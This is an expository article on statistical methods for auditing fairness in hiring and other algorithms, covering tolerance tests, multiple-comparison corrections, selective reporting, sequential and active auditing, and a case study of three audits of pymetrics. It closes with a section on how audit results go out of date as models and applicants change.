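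Paired applications need less data than separate groups for the same precision, because the two answers in a pair seldom differ. Gao, Jiang and Yan found a gap of 2.12 percentage points in GPT-3.5-turbo. If their 24,024 pairs were independent, the margin of error was about 0.3 points. With two separate groups of 24,024 applicants and approval rates near 50%, it would have been about 0.9 points.

### Showing that a disparity is within a tolerance

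To show that a tool is acceptably fair, the auditor has to assume that the disparity is at least as large as some tolerance and look for evidence that it is smaller. This reverses the test that assumes equality and looks for evidence against it. If a regulator tolerates a gap of less than ten percentage points in either direction, the auditor runs two one-sided tests, one to rule out a gap of ten points or more against women and one to rule out such a gap against men. The tool complies if both tests succeed at the 5% level. Equivalently, the auditor can check whether the 90% confidence interval for the gap lies entirely inside the tolerance. The interval is 90% because each test allows a 5% error at its own end.

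The table compares the two approaches for a tool that selected 50% of men and 48% of women.

| Applicants in each group | 90% interval for the gap, in points | Ordinary z-test | Tolerance test (10 points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −9.6 to 13.6 | No significant disparity | Insufficient information |
| 1,000 | −1.7 to 5.7 | No significant disparity | Within tolerance |
| 10,000 | 0.8 to 3.2 | Significant disparity | Within tolerance |

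Although the gap is always two points, the ordinary test gives the vendor its best result with the least data and its worst with the most. *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (2026) recommends the two one-sided tests for this reason. In the large data sets typical of insurance and credit audits, an ordinary test detects even trivial disparities, so a company with a fair system can never pass. It can pass the tolerance test, which also allows a third verdict, "Insufficient Information", in which case the auditor collects more data instead of letting the company pass by default.

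When the data are inconclusive, the ordinary test leaves the burden of proof on the auditor or regulator, because it treats the tool as fair until the data show otherwise. The tolerance test shifts that burden to the company. *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* argues that this is justified because the company controls the system. Black, Gillis and Hall (2024), in *D-Hacking*, reach a similar conclusion from American discrimination law. Courts have long required people who allege discrimination to show that a disparity is substantial and unlikely to be due to chance, although the Supreme Court has declined to say how many standard errors are enough. Black and colleagues argue that companies claiming their models are fair should face comparable scrutiny.

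The burden of proof also affects how much data companies have reason to provide. If a vendor passes unless the auditor proves a disparity, it benefits from handing over few records. Requiring the vendor to prove compliance gives it a reason to hand over many, but a small vendor with 60 applicants could not prove compliance however fair its tool was. The regulator would therefore have to treat "insufficient information" as a reason to collect more data, not as a violation.

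Before punishing a company, though, a regulator should have evidence that the disparity exceeds the tolerance. *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) sets out a test for certifying such violations. The test assumes that the true disparity is exactly at the limit, the hardest compliant case to rule out, and certifies a violation only if the observed result would then be improbable. The paper treats screening, where the priority is not to miss a disparity, as a separate task. An auditor could therefore use one test to decide which tools to examine more closely and a stricter one to accuse a vendor.

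### Small and overlapping groups

Even a large sample can contain very few people from a given subgroup. Suppose a vendor has 2,000 applicants, half of them women, and a tenth of each sex are Black. The auditor can compare 1,000 women with 1,000 men, which is more than enough to detect a ten-point gap, but there are only 100 Black women. If a third of them are over 40, the auditor has only about 33 older Black women in whose results to look for discrimination. Testing each job position separately, as pymetrics did, makes the groups smaller still.

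A larger comparison group helps only a little, because the smaller group limits precision. If the tool selects 40% of Black women and 50% of everyone else, an audit with data on 100 Black women would have only about a 52% chance of detecting the gap, even with data on an unlimited number of other applicants.

Combining two sexes with seven racial categories gives 14 groups and 91 possible pairs. Ajarra and Basu (2026) note in *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* that if an auditor samples each group at random, the number of queries needed rises in proportion to the number of groups. Auditors who write their own test cases can produce as many as they like for each group. Those who depend on records can wait for more applicants, though the tool may change in the meantime, or combine records from similar employers, though the employers may differ. Merging small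 groups into one "minority" category also gives a larger sample, but it may hide a disparity that affects only one of them.

The four-fifths rule is especially unreliable in small samples if the auditor applies it without a test of significance. Suppose a tool selects men and women at the same underlying rate of 50%, and 20 of each apply. The lower selection rate will be less than four-fifths of the higher one about 46% of the time. With 100 of each, this still happens about 11% of the time. The rule can also miss real disparities. If the true rates are 50% for men and 35% for women, a ratio of 0.7, an audit of 20 men and 20 women will still find a ratio of 0.8 or above about 37% of the time.

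### Testing many comparisons at once

Each comparison is another chance of a false alarm. If an auditor makes 100 comparisons at the 5% level and the tool treats every group alike, about five will be significant anyway. If the comparisons are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.95^100 = 99.4%.

The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of comparisons. With 100 comparisons, each must be significant at the 0.05% level. This keeps the chance of any false alarm below 5%, but detecting a gap between 50% and 40% with 80% power now takes about 920 applicants in each group instead of 390, which small groups are the least likely to have.

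The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict. It limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of reported disparities that are due to chance. It uses p-values, where a p-value is the probability that an even-handed tool would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed. To keep the false discovery rate at 5%, the auditor:

1. calculates a p-value for each of the *m* comparisons;
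2. ranks them from smallest to largest;
3. gives the comparison ranked *i* a threshold of 0.05 × *i* ÷ *m*;
4. finds the lowest-placed comparison in the ranking whose p-value is no greater than its threshold;
5. reports that comparison and every one ranked above it.

Suppose there are ten comparisons, and the five smallest p-values are these, with the other five all above 0.1.

| Rank | p-value | Threshold | At or below threshold? |
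|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.005 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.008 | 0.010 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.017 | 0.015 | No |
| 4 | 0.019 | 0.020 | Yes |
| 5 | 0.041 | 0.025 | No |

The auditor reports the first four disparities, including the third, because the fourth met its threshold. The auditor would have reported all five in the table without any correction, and only the first with the Bonferroni correction.

Groups in a fairness audit often overlap, since a Black woman counts among both women and Black applicants, so the comparisons are not independent. *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (2023) proves that the procedure still works in large samples, however the groups overlap, if the outcomes are yes or no. It also suggests a way to look for disadvantaged groups that nobody thought of in advance. The auditor splits the data, searches one part for groups that seem to fare badly, and tests those groups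 on the other part, so that no group is tested on the same data that suggested it. *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) applies the same procedure and calls the quantity it controls the false flagging rate.

A vendor can also abuse a correction. If the vendor in the example added 90 irrelevant comparisons that showed no disparity, the thresholds would be ten times stricter and the auditor would report no disparities. Someone other than the vendor should therefore decide the list of comparisons before the audit begins.

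### Selective reporting and plans registered in advance

The opposite abuse is to run many analyses and report only a favourable one. Suppose a tool's true selection rates are 50% for men and 40% for women, and a vendor draws ten separate samples of 100 men and 100 women. In the most favourable of the ten, women's selection rate will on average be about one percentage point higher than men's. The vendor can truthfully publish that sample, and a reader who does not know about the other nine cannot detect the problem.

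Black and colleagues call this discrimination-hacking, or "d-hacking", after "p-hacking", in which researchers repeat an analysis until a result is statistically significant. It can be deliberate or accidental. To demonstrate it, they trained four types of model on mortgage data from Boston, using software meant to reduce the gap in approval rates between men and women. They did this for ten random divisions of the data into training and test sets. Logistic regression had by far the largest average gap, at 20.1 percentage points, while the others averaged between 9.0 and 10.6. But in one of the ten divisions its gap was only 6.7 points, the smallest of the four, so a lender could have cited that result to present the least fair type of model as the fairest.

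Evaluation choices can have an even larger effect. Simson, Pfisterer and Kern (2024), in *One Model Many Scores*, built 61,440 models to predict who has public health insurance and evaluated each one in 28 ways. They varied whether to drop small racial groups, whether to compare white people with all other groups combined, and whether to use the full test data or a subset, such as Los Angeles. Their unfairness score was the largest gap between any two groups in either true positive rate or false positive rate, so it ran from 0 (equal) to 1. For 94.5% of the models, the highest and lowest scores differed by at least 0.9. One model they examined closely scored 0.64 by their standard method, but between 0.02 and 1.00 by others.

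Some of that spread probably comes from sampling error, because the score depends on the largest gap between any two groups, and a group with only a few people can easily have an error rate of 0 or 1. A vendor could truthfully give this as its reason for dropping a small group, but the score would then hide how the system treated that group's members. Simson and colleagues recommend publishing the results of all plausible evaluations. Running them takes little computing power when the model is already fixed.

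*Fairness Hacking* (2023) applies the charge to the choice of metric and calls Northpointe's defence of COMPAS perhaps the most famous case. That seems too harsh, because Northpointe used a reasonable measure and ProPublica had already published its own. The charge fits better when a company calculates several metrics and hides the ones its product fails.

Black and colleagues propose that companies record every analysis they run and register their fairness testing plan in advance. A useful plan for a hiring audit would state the measure, the groups, the dates the records cover, the reasons for excluding anyone, the tolerance, the sample size, and the correction for multiple comparisons. The auditor could still explore the data, but would report those results separately. Readers could then check the report against the plan to see whether any planned comparison was missing.

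Registration works best for data that do not exist yet. With existing records, a vendor can run the tests privately and then register a plan it knows its tool will pass. Black and colleagues acknowledge that registration has limits outside experiments. They also suggest that a regulator test models on a data set that companies have not seen, and replace the data regularly so that developers cannot learn to pass the test. An outside auditor could do something similar by registering a plan to test the tool on next quarter's applicants.

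### Checking results as they arrive

A fixed sample can be larger than necessary. If a tool selects 60% of men and 20% of women, the disparity will be obvious long before the auditor has 390 of each. But an auditor who runs an ordinary test after every batch, and stops as soon as the result is significant, will raise far too many false alarms. The 5% error rate applies to one test at a sample size chosen in advance. As data accumulate, the measured gap moves up and down randomly, and each test is another chance to find it large enough to count as significant. A tool that selects both groups at the same underlying rate has about a 19% chance of failing at least one of ten evenly spaced tests, and is certain to fail eventually if there is no limit on the number of tests.

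Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, offer a test that allows the auditor to look after every applicant and stop at any time. The auditor plays an imaginary betting game against the claim that the tool is fair:

1. The auditor starts with a stake of 1.
2. Before seeing the next man and woman, the auditor chooses a fraction, λ, of the stake to bet that the tool will select the man and reject the woman. A negative λ is a bet on the reverse.
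3. The stake is multiplied by 1 + λ if the tool selects only the man, and by 1 − λ if it selects only the woman. It stays the same if the tool treats them alike.
4. The auditor adjusts λ in light of the results so far and repeats the process with the next pair.
5. If the stake ever reaches 20, the auditor declares the tool unfair.

If the tool selects men and women at the same rate, wins and losses are equally likely, and no way of choosing λ makes the stake grow on average. The chance that the stake ever reaches 20 is then at most 1 in 20, or 5%. If the chance were higher, the auditor could plan to stop at 20 and expect to end with more than the original 1, which is impossible in a fair game. This result, known as Ville's inequality, holds however long the game lasts, so checking the stake repeatedly does not raise the chance above 5%.

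If the true rates are 50% and 40%, the tool selects only the man in 30% of pairs and only the woman in 20%. The best λ is 0.2, and the logarithm of the stake then grows on average by

0.3 × ln 1.2 + 0.2 × ln 0.8 = 0.010

per pair. Reaching 20 takes about 300 pairs on average, fewer than the 390 in the fixed plan, though some audits would take much longer. A real auditor would also need more than this, because the best λ depends on the unknown rates and has to be learned along the way. Halving the gap roughly quadruples the wait, as it does with a fixed sample.

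Chugg and colleagues compared the betting method with ordinary tests on credit, census and health-insurance data. Repeating an ordinary test on successive batches without correction produced far too many false alarms. Tightening the threshold with each batch mostly solved that problem but made the test slow to detect real disparities. The betting method kept false alarms below the intended rate and, at any given false-alarm rate, was almost always the fastest to detect disparities. The comparison did not include other sequential tests. To allow a tolerance, the auditor splits the initial stake between two games, one for each direction, and subtracts the tolerated gap from every result. Failing to reach 20 does not prove that the tool is fair, however long the game lasts.

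*Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris, 2026) presents a test that lets an auditor conclude either that the gap exceeds the tolerance or that it falls within it. After each query, the auditor compares how well the data fit the most plausible gap on each side of the tolerance. The auditor stops when one fits sufficiently better than the other, or declares the audit inconclusive if the queries run out first.

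They tested this on models that predict whether people earn more than $50,000, with a tolerance of five percentage points and a limit of 4,000 queries. When the gap between men and women in positive predictions was about 17 points, the auditor found the violation in every run, after an average of 191 queries for one model and 215 for the other. When the gap was about 9 points, the averages were 2,349 and 2,412 queries, and between a quarter and a third of runs were inconclusive. A single test after all 4,000 queries gave the correct verdict in at least 95% of runs.

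A measure that counts only people who actually earn more than $50,000 was harder to audit because it uses fewer people. With gaps of about 8 points on this measure, 70% or 80% of the sequential audits were inconclusive. The fixed test was always right, but it examined all 3,362 eligible people, the same data that defined the correct answer. The sequential auditor rarely reached a wrong verdict, though its stopping thresholds don't guarantee an error rate.

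Access to the models' raw scores, before their conversion to probabilities, reduced the average number of queries for the 9-point gaps to about 700. This benefit was much larger than the one Goyal, Cen and Ho found from deeper access, but the auditor was no longer testing quite the same thing, because a gap in average raw scores may differ from the gap in decisions. For the second measure, the raw scores gave no consistent advantage.

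### Choosing the most informative queries

Active auditors save queries by choosing what to ask next, whereas sequential auditors do so by stopping early. In *Audit Me If You Can*, Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues (2026) begin with a small, balanced set of queries. They then train two small models to reproduce the answers so far, one with as much unfairness as possible and the other with as little as possible. The gap between the two levels of unfairness shows how much uncertainty remains. They query the cases on which the models disagree most, retrain both models, and repeat until the gap is narrow enough.

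Both tests measured the gap between groups in how reliably a system scores a true case above a false one. The first used a hate-speech detector that the researchers had deliberately made biased. Active auditing brought the average error below 0.02 after 144 queries, compared with 5,956 for random sampling balanced across groups. In the second, GPT-4.1-mini, an OpenAI model, inferred people's occupations from their biographies. To reach the same error, active auditing needed 340 queries and balanced sampling needed 1,748. The difference was smaller when an error of 0.05 was acceptable, at 148 queries against 212 for GPT-4.1-mini. The figures for balanced sampling varied widely between runs, so the ratios are rough.

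Besides queries, the method needs a large pool of cases, about 50,000 in each test, with known groups and correct answers, which hiring data seldom provide. Retraining the two models also takes a lot of computing power. For the first 100 to 120 queries to GPT-4.1-mini, active auditing was less accurate than ordinary sampling, and its ranges contained the true value less often than in the first test. Hartmann and colleagues advise treating the range as a working guide, not a guarantee, when the small models differ greatly from the audited one. They still prefer reporting a range to reporting a pass or fail, and would declare a violation only if the whole range lay beyond the legal limit.

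Ajarra and Basu's auditor queries one person from each group at a time and sees only how the answers differ. After 1,000 queries, its estimates were generally more accurate than those from random sampling. Ajarra and Basu also tested it against a company that falsifies some answers to look fair. To counter this, the auditor asks many similar questions and takes the most common answer. In one test, the company could tamper with up to 40% of answers, and the error rose only from 0.019 to 0.021. Ajarra and Basu assume that the company answers honestly more than half the time.

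### Errors that more data cannot cure

All these calculations measure sampling error, the variation due to which applicants happened to be in the sample. They assume that the auditor drew the sample fairly. If some people were less likely to be included for reasons related to the outcome being measured, collecting more data won't remove the bias and will make the auditor more confident in a wrong answer.

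Suppose again that a tool selects 50% of men and 40% of women, but that half of the rejected women are missing from the vendor's records. Of every 100 women, the auditor sees 40 who were selected and 30 who were rejected, so the selection rate for women appears to be 57%. With records of 100,000 men and 70,000 women, the 95% interval for the impact ratio is 1.13 to 1.15, and the auditor would report with great confidence that the tool favours women, although it selects men at a higher rate.

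A complete sample from one place can also mislead auditors about another. In a second experiment by Black and colleagues, a mortgage model had a gap of 8.7 percentage points between men and women in the part of Boston they had trained it on, but 30.6 points in another part. Testing more borrowers from the first area would not have revealed the larger gap.

Honest auditors can get very different results when their data differ. In *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing*, Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues (2026) divided online comments among 20 simulated auditors, who each measured how often a language model labelled comments about two groups as toxic. When the auditors had similar mixtures of comments, the middle 90% of their estimates of the disparity between the groups covered a range of 0.14, on a scale from −1 to 1. When the mixtures were very different, the range was 1.81, and many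 auditors got the direction of the disparity wrong. Averaging the estimates did not solve the problem. Adding up the auditors' counts before calculating the rates did, but only because the 20 auditors' comments together represented the whole population.

Weighting can correct an uneven sample if the auditor knows how the records were selected. If applicants from one region are twice as common in the sample as in reality, each should count half as much. Chugg and colleagues added such weights to their betting test. The weighted test kept its error rate on insurance data that oversampled some regions, but took longer to detect the disparity. Weights cannot restore records that a vendor removed for unknown reasons, though an auditor who knows how many are missing can calculate the best and worst results they could have produced.

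An auditor who has to choose should therefore prefer a small random sample from the complete list of applicants to a much larger file selected by the vendor. A random sample of 400 men and 400 women would estimate the gap with a margin of error of about seven percentage points, whereas the estimate from the 170,000 records in the example above would be off by 17 points.

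## Three examinations of one hiring vendor

The way an auditor groups records can matter as much as the number of records. Three teams have examined pymetrics, a company that screens job applicants with online games, and all three used the impact ratio. The company's own researchers found that its models complied with the four-fifths rule. *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, 2021), which reports an audit that pymetrics paid for, found the same. But *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) found adverse impact against Black applicants in about one in ten of the positions it could test.

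The games measure traits such as willingness to take risks, processing speed and altruism. For each client, at least 50 employees who already do the job play the games, and pymetrics trains a model to distinguish these employees from other players in its database. The model scores each applicant and recommends those above a cut-off. The model does not use the applicant's race, but it can still disadvantage a racial group whose members tend to play differently from the current employees.

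| | Company's own study | Wilson and colleagues | Bommasani and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who paid | pymetrics, which employed the researchers | pymetrics, through a grant to Northeastern University | pymetrics supplied the data; the agreement mentions no payment |
| What they could see | Results for about 400,000 candidates at 26 employers | Source code, records of how seven models were built, and the data for one | Scores for 4.2 million applications to 156 employers |
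| What they asked | What is the average impact ratio of models in use? | Does the company's test of new models work as described? | Does each position show adverse impact? |
| What they found | An average Black–white ratio of 0.93 | It does | 10.6% of positions did against Black applicants, and 5.3% against Asian applicants |

### The company's average

The company's study covers 60 models that North American employers commissioned in 2019 and 2020. For each model, the researchers calculated the ratio of Black to white selection rates. They left out models with very few Black candidates and averaged the other 52, giving more weight to those with more minority candidates. The average was 0.93, compared with 0.97 for Hispanic and white candidates and 0.98 for women and men.

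An average ratio can be well above 0.8 even if some models fall below 0.8. The standard deviation of the Black–white ratio was 0.10, so if the ratios followed a bell curve around 0.93, about 10%, or five models, would be below 0.8. The real distribution may have had a different shape, and chance would account for some of the low ratios. Still, the company's own figures were compatible with the kind of failure Bommasani and colleagues later found.

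### The audit that pymetrics paid for

Wilson and colleagues at Northeastern University took several steps to protect their independence. The university received all the money before the auditors delivered their findings. The auditors did not tell pymetrics which tests they planned, and the contract let them publish unfavourable results after giving the company 30 days to fix any problems. Wilson's web page, *Algorithm Audits*, includes the contract, the budget and an agreement in which Wilson promised not to work for pymetrics' competitors. Four pymetrics employees are co-authors of the 2021 paper, but the auditors alone wrote the final report, *Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process* (Wilson, Mislove and colleagues). The public version omits a section on how pymetrics trains its models, which the auditors removed at the company's request.

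The audit examined pymetrics' claim that it releases only models that comply with the four-fifths rule. The company tests each new model on a reference group, typically more than 10,000 past players who have stated their race and sex. If a model fails, the company retrains or abandons it.

The auditors confirmed that the code did this calculation correctly and that the models did not use race or sex as inputs. They tried and failed to get a biased model past the test by supplying rigged training data. The software did not stop employees from releasing an untested model, but the company required a checklist of more than 100 questions and a review by a second data scientist. The auditors considered these steps reasonable protection.

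The auditors also looked at how pymetrics fills in missing game results, because some racial groups had more missing results than others. The company uses the median result of all players, which could mislead if groups play differently. Depending on the statistical test, 18% to 33% of comparisons of game features by race showed a significant difference. But when the auditors filled the gaps in other ways, the one model they had data for still complied, even if it accepted only the top fifth of players.

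Wilson and colleagues concluded that pymetrics had passed, subject to the limits of the audit. They had agreed in advance not to question the four-fifths rule or examine combinations of race and sex, and they did not assess whether the games predict job performance. They also did not examine the annual checks that pymetrics said it ran on models already in use. The audit therefore showed how models performed on the reference group but not how they treated applicants. They recognised that the two groups might differ and relied on the annual checks as a safeguard.

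In Axios' *Taming the wild west of AI-based hiring*, Frida Polli of pymetrics described the audit more broadly, saying that the company had hired the team to ensure that its tests did not have a disparate impact by race or gender. Sarah Bana, a co-author of the 2026 study, told the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) that buyers tend to take an audit at face value.

### Four million applications, one position at a time

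Bommasani and colleagues obtained the scores for 4,197,168 applications that 3,372,132 people submitted to 1,746 positions between December 2018 and December 2022. The jobs ranged from warehouse work to finance and software development. On average, a position attracted 2,404 applications and the model recommended 58% of them. The researchers treat the rest as rejected, because employers with so many applicants are unlikely to look at people the model did not recommend.

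When they pooled all the positions, the selection rates were 58.3% for white applicants, 56.8% for Hispanic applicants, 53.3% for Asian applicants and 52.5% for Black applicants. The lowest impact ratio among these groups was

52.5 ÷ 58.3 = 0.90,

which passes the four-fifths rule.

They then tested each position separately, leaving out those where fewer than 30 applicants had stated their race. They counted a position as showing adverse impact if a group's impact ratio was below 0.8 and the gap was statistically significant in a z-test after a Benjamini–Hochberg correction for the number of positions.

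| Group | Positions tested | Positions with adverse impact | Share of the group's applications that went to those positions | Share of the group's applicants who applied to at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 772 | 82 (10.6%) | 25.9% | 30.7% |
| Asian | 883 | 47 (5.3%) | 14.7% | 18.5% |
| Hispanic | 748 | 6 (0.8%) | 1.6% | 2.0% |
| White | 877 | 4 (0.5%) | 0.8% | 1.1% |

The affected positions received 39,986 applications from Black applicants and 115,317 from Asian applicants. If the models had recommended these applicants at the same rate as the most selected group, they would have recommended another 11,513 applications from Black applicants and 29,320 from Asian applicants. The share of applications is much larger than the share of positions partly because a disparity is easier to detect in a position with many applicants.

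Comparing each group with whichever group did best tends to exaggerate disparities, because that group may have done best by chance. But this is unlikely to explain the main result. The same method found adverse impact against Hispanic applicants in only six positions, although there were nearly as many Hispanic applicants as Black ones in the data. Without the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, the number of positions with adverse impact against Black applicants rises from 82 to 136. Bommasani and colleagues think the uncorrected figure may be equally relevant to law enforcement, since an agency may investigate employers selectively.

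The study also covered the combinations of race and sex that the earlier audit had left out. About 44% of Black women's applications and 35% of Black men's went to positions with adverse impact against their group. These figures cannot be compared directly with the 26% for all Black applicants, because the comparison group here is the most selected combination of race and sex.

### How pooling hides a disparity

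Suppose that a vendor screens applicants for two jobs, and that 100 people from each of two groups apply for each job.

| | Selected from group A | Selected from group B | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job 1 | 60 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 0.5 |
| Job 2 | 30 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 0.5 |
| Both jobs | 90 of 200 | 90 of 200 | 1.0 |

Each job has a severe disparity, but the pooled ratio is perfect because the two disparities cancel out. Group B applicants are still at a disadvantage for the first job.

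In Dunham's *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* (2026), Bana gives a similar example of a model that favours a group for warehouse jobs and disfavours it for finance jobs, and says the study found roughly this. The published figures suggest otherwise. If many positions had strongly favoured Black applicants, they would have shown adverse impact against white applicants, and only four positions did. More likely, many milder results diluted the severe ones. Suppose there are ten jobs with equal numbers of applicants, and the model selects 58% of white applicants for each. If it selects 54% of Black applicants for nine of the jobs and 30% for the tenth, the pooled ratio is 0.89, although the ratio for the tenth job is 0.52.

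Smaller pools can have the same problem. The average ratio for Black applicants to computing and mathematical jobs was 0.81, just above the threshold, but 17% of these positions showed adverse impact against them.

Pooling can also create a disparity that doesn't exist within any single job. Suppose a tool selects 60% of applicants for one job and 20% for another, regardless of group. If 800 people from group A apply for the first job and 200 for the second, while 200 from group B apply for the first and 800 for the second, the pooled selection rates are 52% for group A and 28% for group B, an impact ratio of 0.54. A vendor whose models treat groups equally could therefore benefit from testing each job separately.

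Under the federal guidelines, employers assess adverse impact job by job. Bommasani and colleagues call reliance on pooled figures alone "an improper, or at minimum an incomplete, interpretation", and note that New York City's guidance on bias audits appears to allow it. Bana told Dunham that the employer, not the vendor, is legally exposed. An employer that sees only the vendor's pooled ratio cannot tell whether its own vacancies show adverse impact. But testing each job separately requires more data, and Bommasani and colleagues could test fewer than half of the 1,746 positions for adverse impact against Black applicants.

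### Rejection by several employers

The researchers had to link records across employers to study whether the same person does badly in several applications. More than 500,000 people applied to at least two positions. Pymetrics reuses a person's game results for 330 days, and 42 models served more than one company, so someone whose results do not suit one model may also do badly in other applications.

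Among people who applied to four positions, 10% received no recommendation. If the decisions were independent and each model rejected 41.8% of applicants, the average rate, the figure would be about 3% (0.418^4). Among the 522 people who applied to ten positions, 4% received no recommendation.

The researchers also had pymetrics run 939 applicants through 495 models. Every applicant received a recommendation from at least 52 of the models. But in random samples of the models each applicant might plausibly have faced, it took 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected every time below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

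It is less clear that relying on one vendor caused the extra rejections, because a person poorly suited to a type of work might also fail several unrelated tests. For comparison, Bommasani and colleagues use a study that sent fictitious applications to 108 large American companies, where the share of applicants rejected everywhere was close to what independent decisions would produce. But the résumés in that study were designed to be equally appealing, so there was little reason for the same fictitious applicant to fail everywhere. Real applicants differ in ability, which the researchers acknowledge they could not measure. An auditor who saw only one employer's records could not have detected the pattern of rejections across employers.

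### What the data agreement allowed

The study's data agreement, reproduced in an appendix, gave pymetrics no veto over publication. The company had 30 days to review a draft and could require the researchers to delete information it had supplied in writing and clearly marked as confidential. It could also delay publication by up to 30 more days to file a patent application. If the findings were negative, it could start to fix the problems and have the researchers describe its efforts in the publication, but the published study describes no such efforts.

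Other terms gave the company some influence while the work was under way. The researchers had to send it progress reports, and either side could end the agreement with 30 days' notice. After termination, the researchers could still have published what they had already found, but they would have had to stop using the data.

The terms also make the results hard to check. The researchers could not share the data and had to delete them within 24 hours of the agreement's end. Their access expired on December 31, 2025, about five months before the study appeared. They have published their code, but nobody can rerun it on the original records without the company's cooperation. By contrast, ProPublica released its COMPAS data, and another analyst found an error in them.

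The company has not yet offered a public rebuttal. Harver, its owner since 2022, did not respond to a request for comment, according to *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’* (Lichtenberg, 2026). In an earlier white paper, pymetrics (2023) said it removes bias from each algorithm to comply with EEOC rules. The company could cite the Northeastern audit in support, but that audit covered only the pre-release test.

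### Missing information

About 60% of applicants have no recorded race. Some were never asked, because each employer decided whether pymetrics could ask. In the company's own study, an average of 85% of candidates answered its survey. Bommasani and colleagues expect that they undercounted the positions with adverse impact, since they could not test those with too few answers. That is plausible for the count, but the percentages could be too high or too low if the missing applicants and positions differ from the rest.

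The study applies an American standard to a worldwide service. Of the applicants who gave a country, about 35% were in the United States, and the most common city was London, so some of the positions probably fall outside US employment law. If a position drew applicants from several countries, a gap between racial groups may also partly reflect differences between countries.

The researchers used a single cut-off for every position, as pymetrics recommended, but some employers sorted applicants into three or five tiers. The records do not show whom employers hired. Because the data end in 2022, the results may not apply to the models Harver sells now.

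None of the three teams tested whether people who do well at the games go on to do well at the job. In its study, the company checked whether its models could recognise current employees whose results it had held back from training, which is a weaker test. Without evidence on job performance, nobody can say whether an employer could justify the disparities in court, or whether another model would have served the employer equally well with less adverse impact.

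### Independence, access or the unit of analysis

The clearest evidence concerns the unit of analysis, because Bommasani and colleagues could change it while keeping the data the same. The scores passed the four-fifths rule when pooled across positions, but analyzing each position separately revealed adverse impact against Black applicants in 82 of them. pymetrics already had the scores and could have done the same calculation.

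The Northeastern auditors, however, examined a test that pymetrics applied to each model separately, so pooling does not explain their result. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that it does when they say on their project website that earlier studies found little adverse impact because they looked at the vendor's data as a whole, and link to that audit. The auditors did lack records of real applicants.

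A model that passes when tested on the reference group can still fail on applicants. Suppose a bank's model selects 50% of white players and 45% of Black players in the reference group, a ratio of 0.90. If white people who apply to banks play more like the bank's staff than white players in general do, the model might select 60% of the white applicants and still only 45% of the Black ones, which would lower the ratio to 0.75. The auditors would have needed different data to discover this, and a different contract for publishing their findings would not have helped.

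The effect of independence is harder to isolate. Both university teams could publish unfavourable results, but the Northeastern team had agreed to judge pymetrics by the company's own claim. The 2026 team's agreement was mainly about repeated rejection but also allowed "various group-level analyses", so the researchers could test each position. This suggests that freedom to choose the question mattered, although the 2026 team also had far more data. The company's researchers also had access to real results but chose to report averages. Their employer's interest in a favourable result may have influenced that choice, but this comparison cannot prove it.

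The three teams also examined different models over different periods, so the failures in 2026 may involve models that the earlier work never covered. It is not known how many failing models the company's annual checks caught. Harver could answer part of the question by running the models for the 82 positions on the reference groups that pymetrics originally used. If the models passed, the reference groups were a poor guide to real applicants, and if they failed, pymetrics had not applied its own test properly.

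## How long an audit result stays true

Every audit describes one version of a system, with particular settings and applicants, over a limited period, as the three examinations of pymetrics did. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (2026) formally limits a certificate to the data source, model and evaluation rule used in the audit. Changing any of them creates a new claim that needs a new certificate.

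### How a result goes out of date

The impact ratio can change when the applicants change, even if the tool stays the same. Suppose a tool recommends 60% of applicants with a degree and 20% of those without, regardless of sex. If half the men and half the women have degrees, it recommends 40% of each, and the impact ratio is 1. If the employer then advertises more widely, and next year only a quarter of the women but still half the men have degrees, the tool will recommend 30% of the women and the ratio will fall to 0.75.

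*Emerging algorithmic bias* (Davis, Dorn and colleagues, 2025) found that performance gaps between groups shifted over time even in models that nobody had altered. The study trained models on 2013 records from US veterans' hospitals to predict death, readmission and pneumonia after surgery, then tracked their performance by race and sex for ten years. The data covered 1.74 million operations.

An auditor can allow for some of this in advance. *From Fragile to Certified* (Ehyaei, Farnadi and Samadi, 2025) proposes reporting the worst disparity across every population within a chosen distance of the audited one. Distance here means how far people's features, such as years of experience, would have to shift to turn one population into the other. Someone still has to choose the distance, and the method assumes that each group's size and its share of qualified people stay the same.

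The employer can also change the cut-off, which may alter the impact ratio sharply even if the model stays the same. If the auditor published the ratio at several cut-offs, readers can look up the ratio for the new cut-off.

Other changes come from the model's provider. Many tools now run on a language model that the vendor rents from a company such as OpenAI or Google. The provider may keep the same model but change how it serves it, such as the hardware, safety filters or default settings. *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) calls this version drift. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) cites infrastructure bugs that degraded the answers of Anthropic's Claude models in 2025. The bugs went unnoticed for weeks, although at their peak they affected 16% of requests to one model.

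The provider may also retire the model or replace it, which Facchini calls product drift. In January 2026, Together AI, which hosts other developers' models, began redirecting requests for a model made by the French developer Mistral to an entirely different model.

### One audit, three times in 13 months

Facchini measured both kinds of drift by repeating the same audit in September 2025, September 2026 and October 2026. Each language model played a venture capitalist reading a short start-up pitch and deciding whether to invest and how much. Within each comparison, only the founder's name, pronouns and university varied. The 36 names suggested a man or a woman of one of six origins: white American, French, Han Chinese, Latin American, Kurdish or Roma. Half the founders had attended Harvard, Oxford or Tsinghua, and the other half had attended the University of Utah, the University of Sussex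 or the Harbin Institute of Technology. This gave 216 profiles, and each model judged every profile 25 times per pitch. The three rounds took 248,400 requests to models from five providers.

Facchini studied the preference for elite universities because it was large and appeared in all the models, which makes changes easier to detect. The preference is not necessarily unfair, and an investor might defend it.

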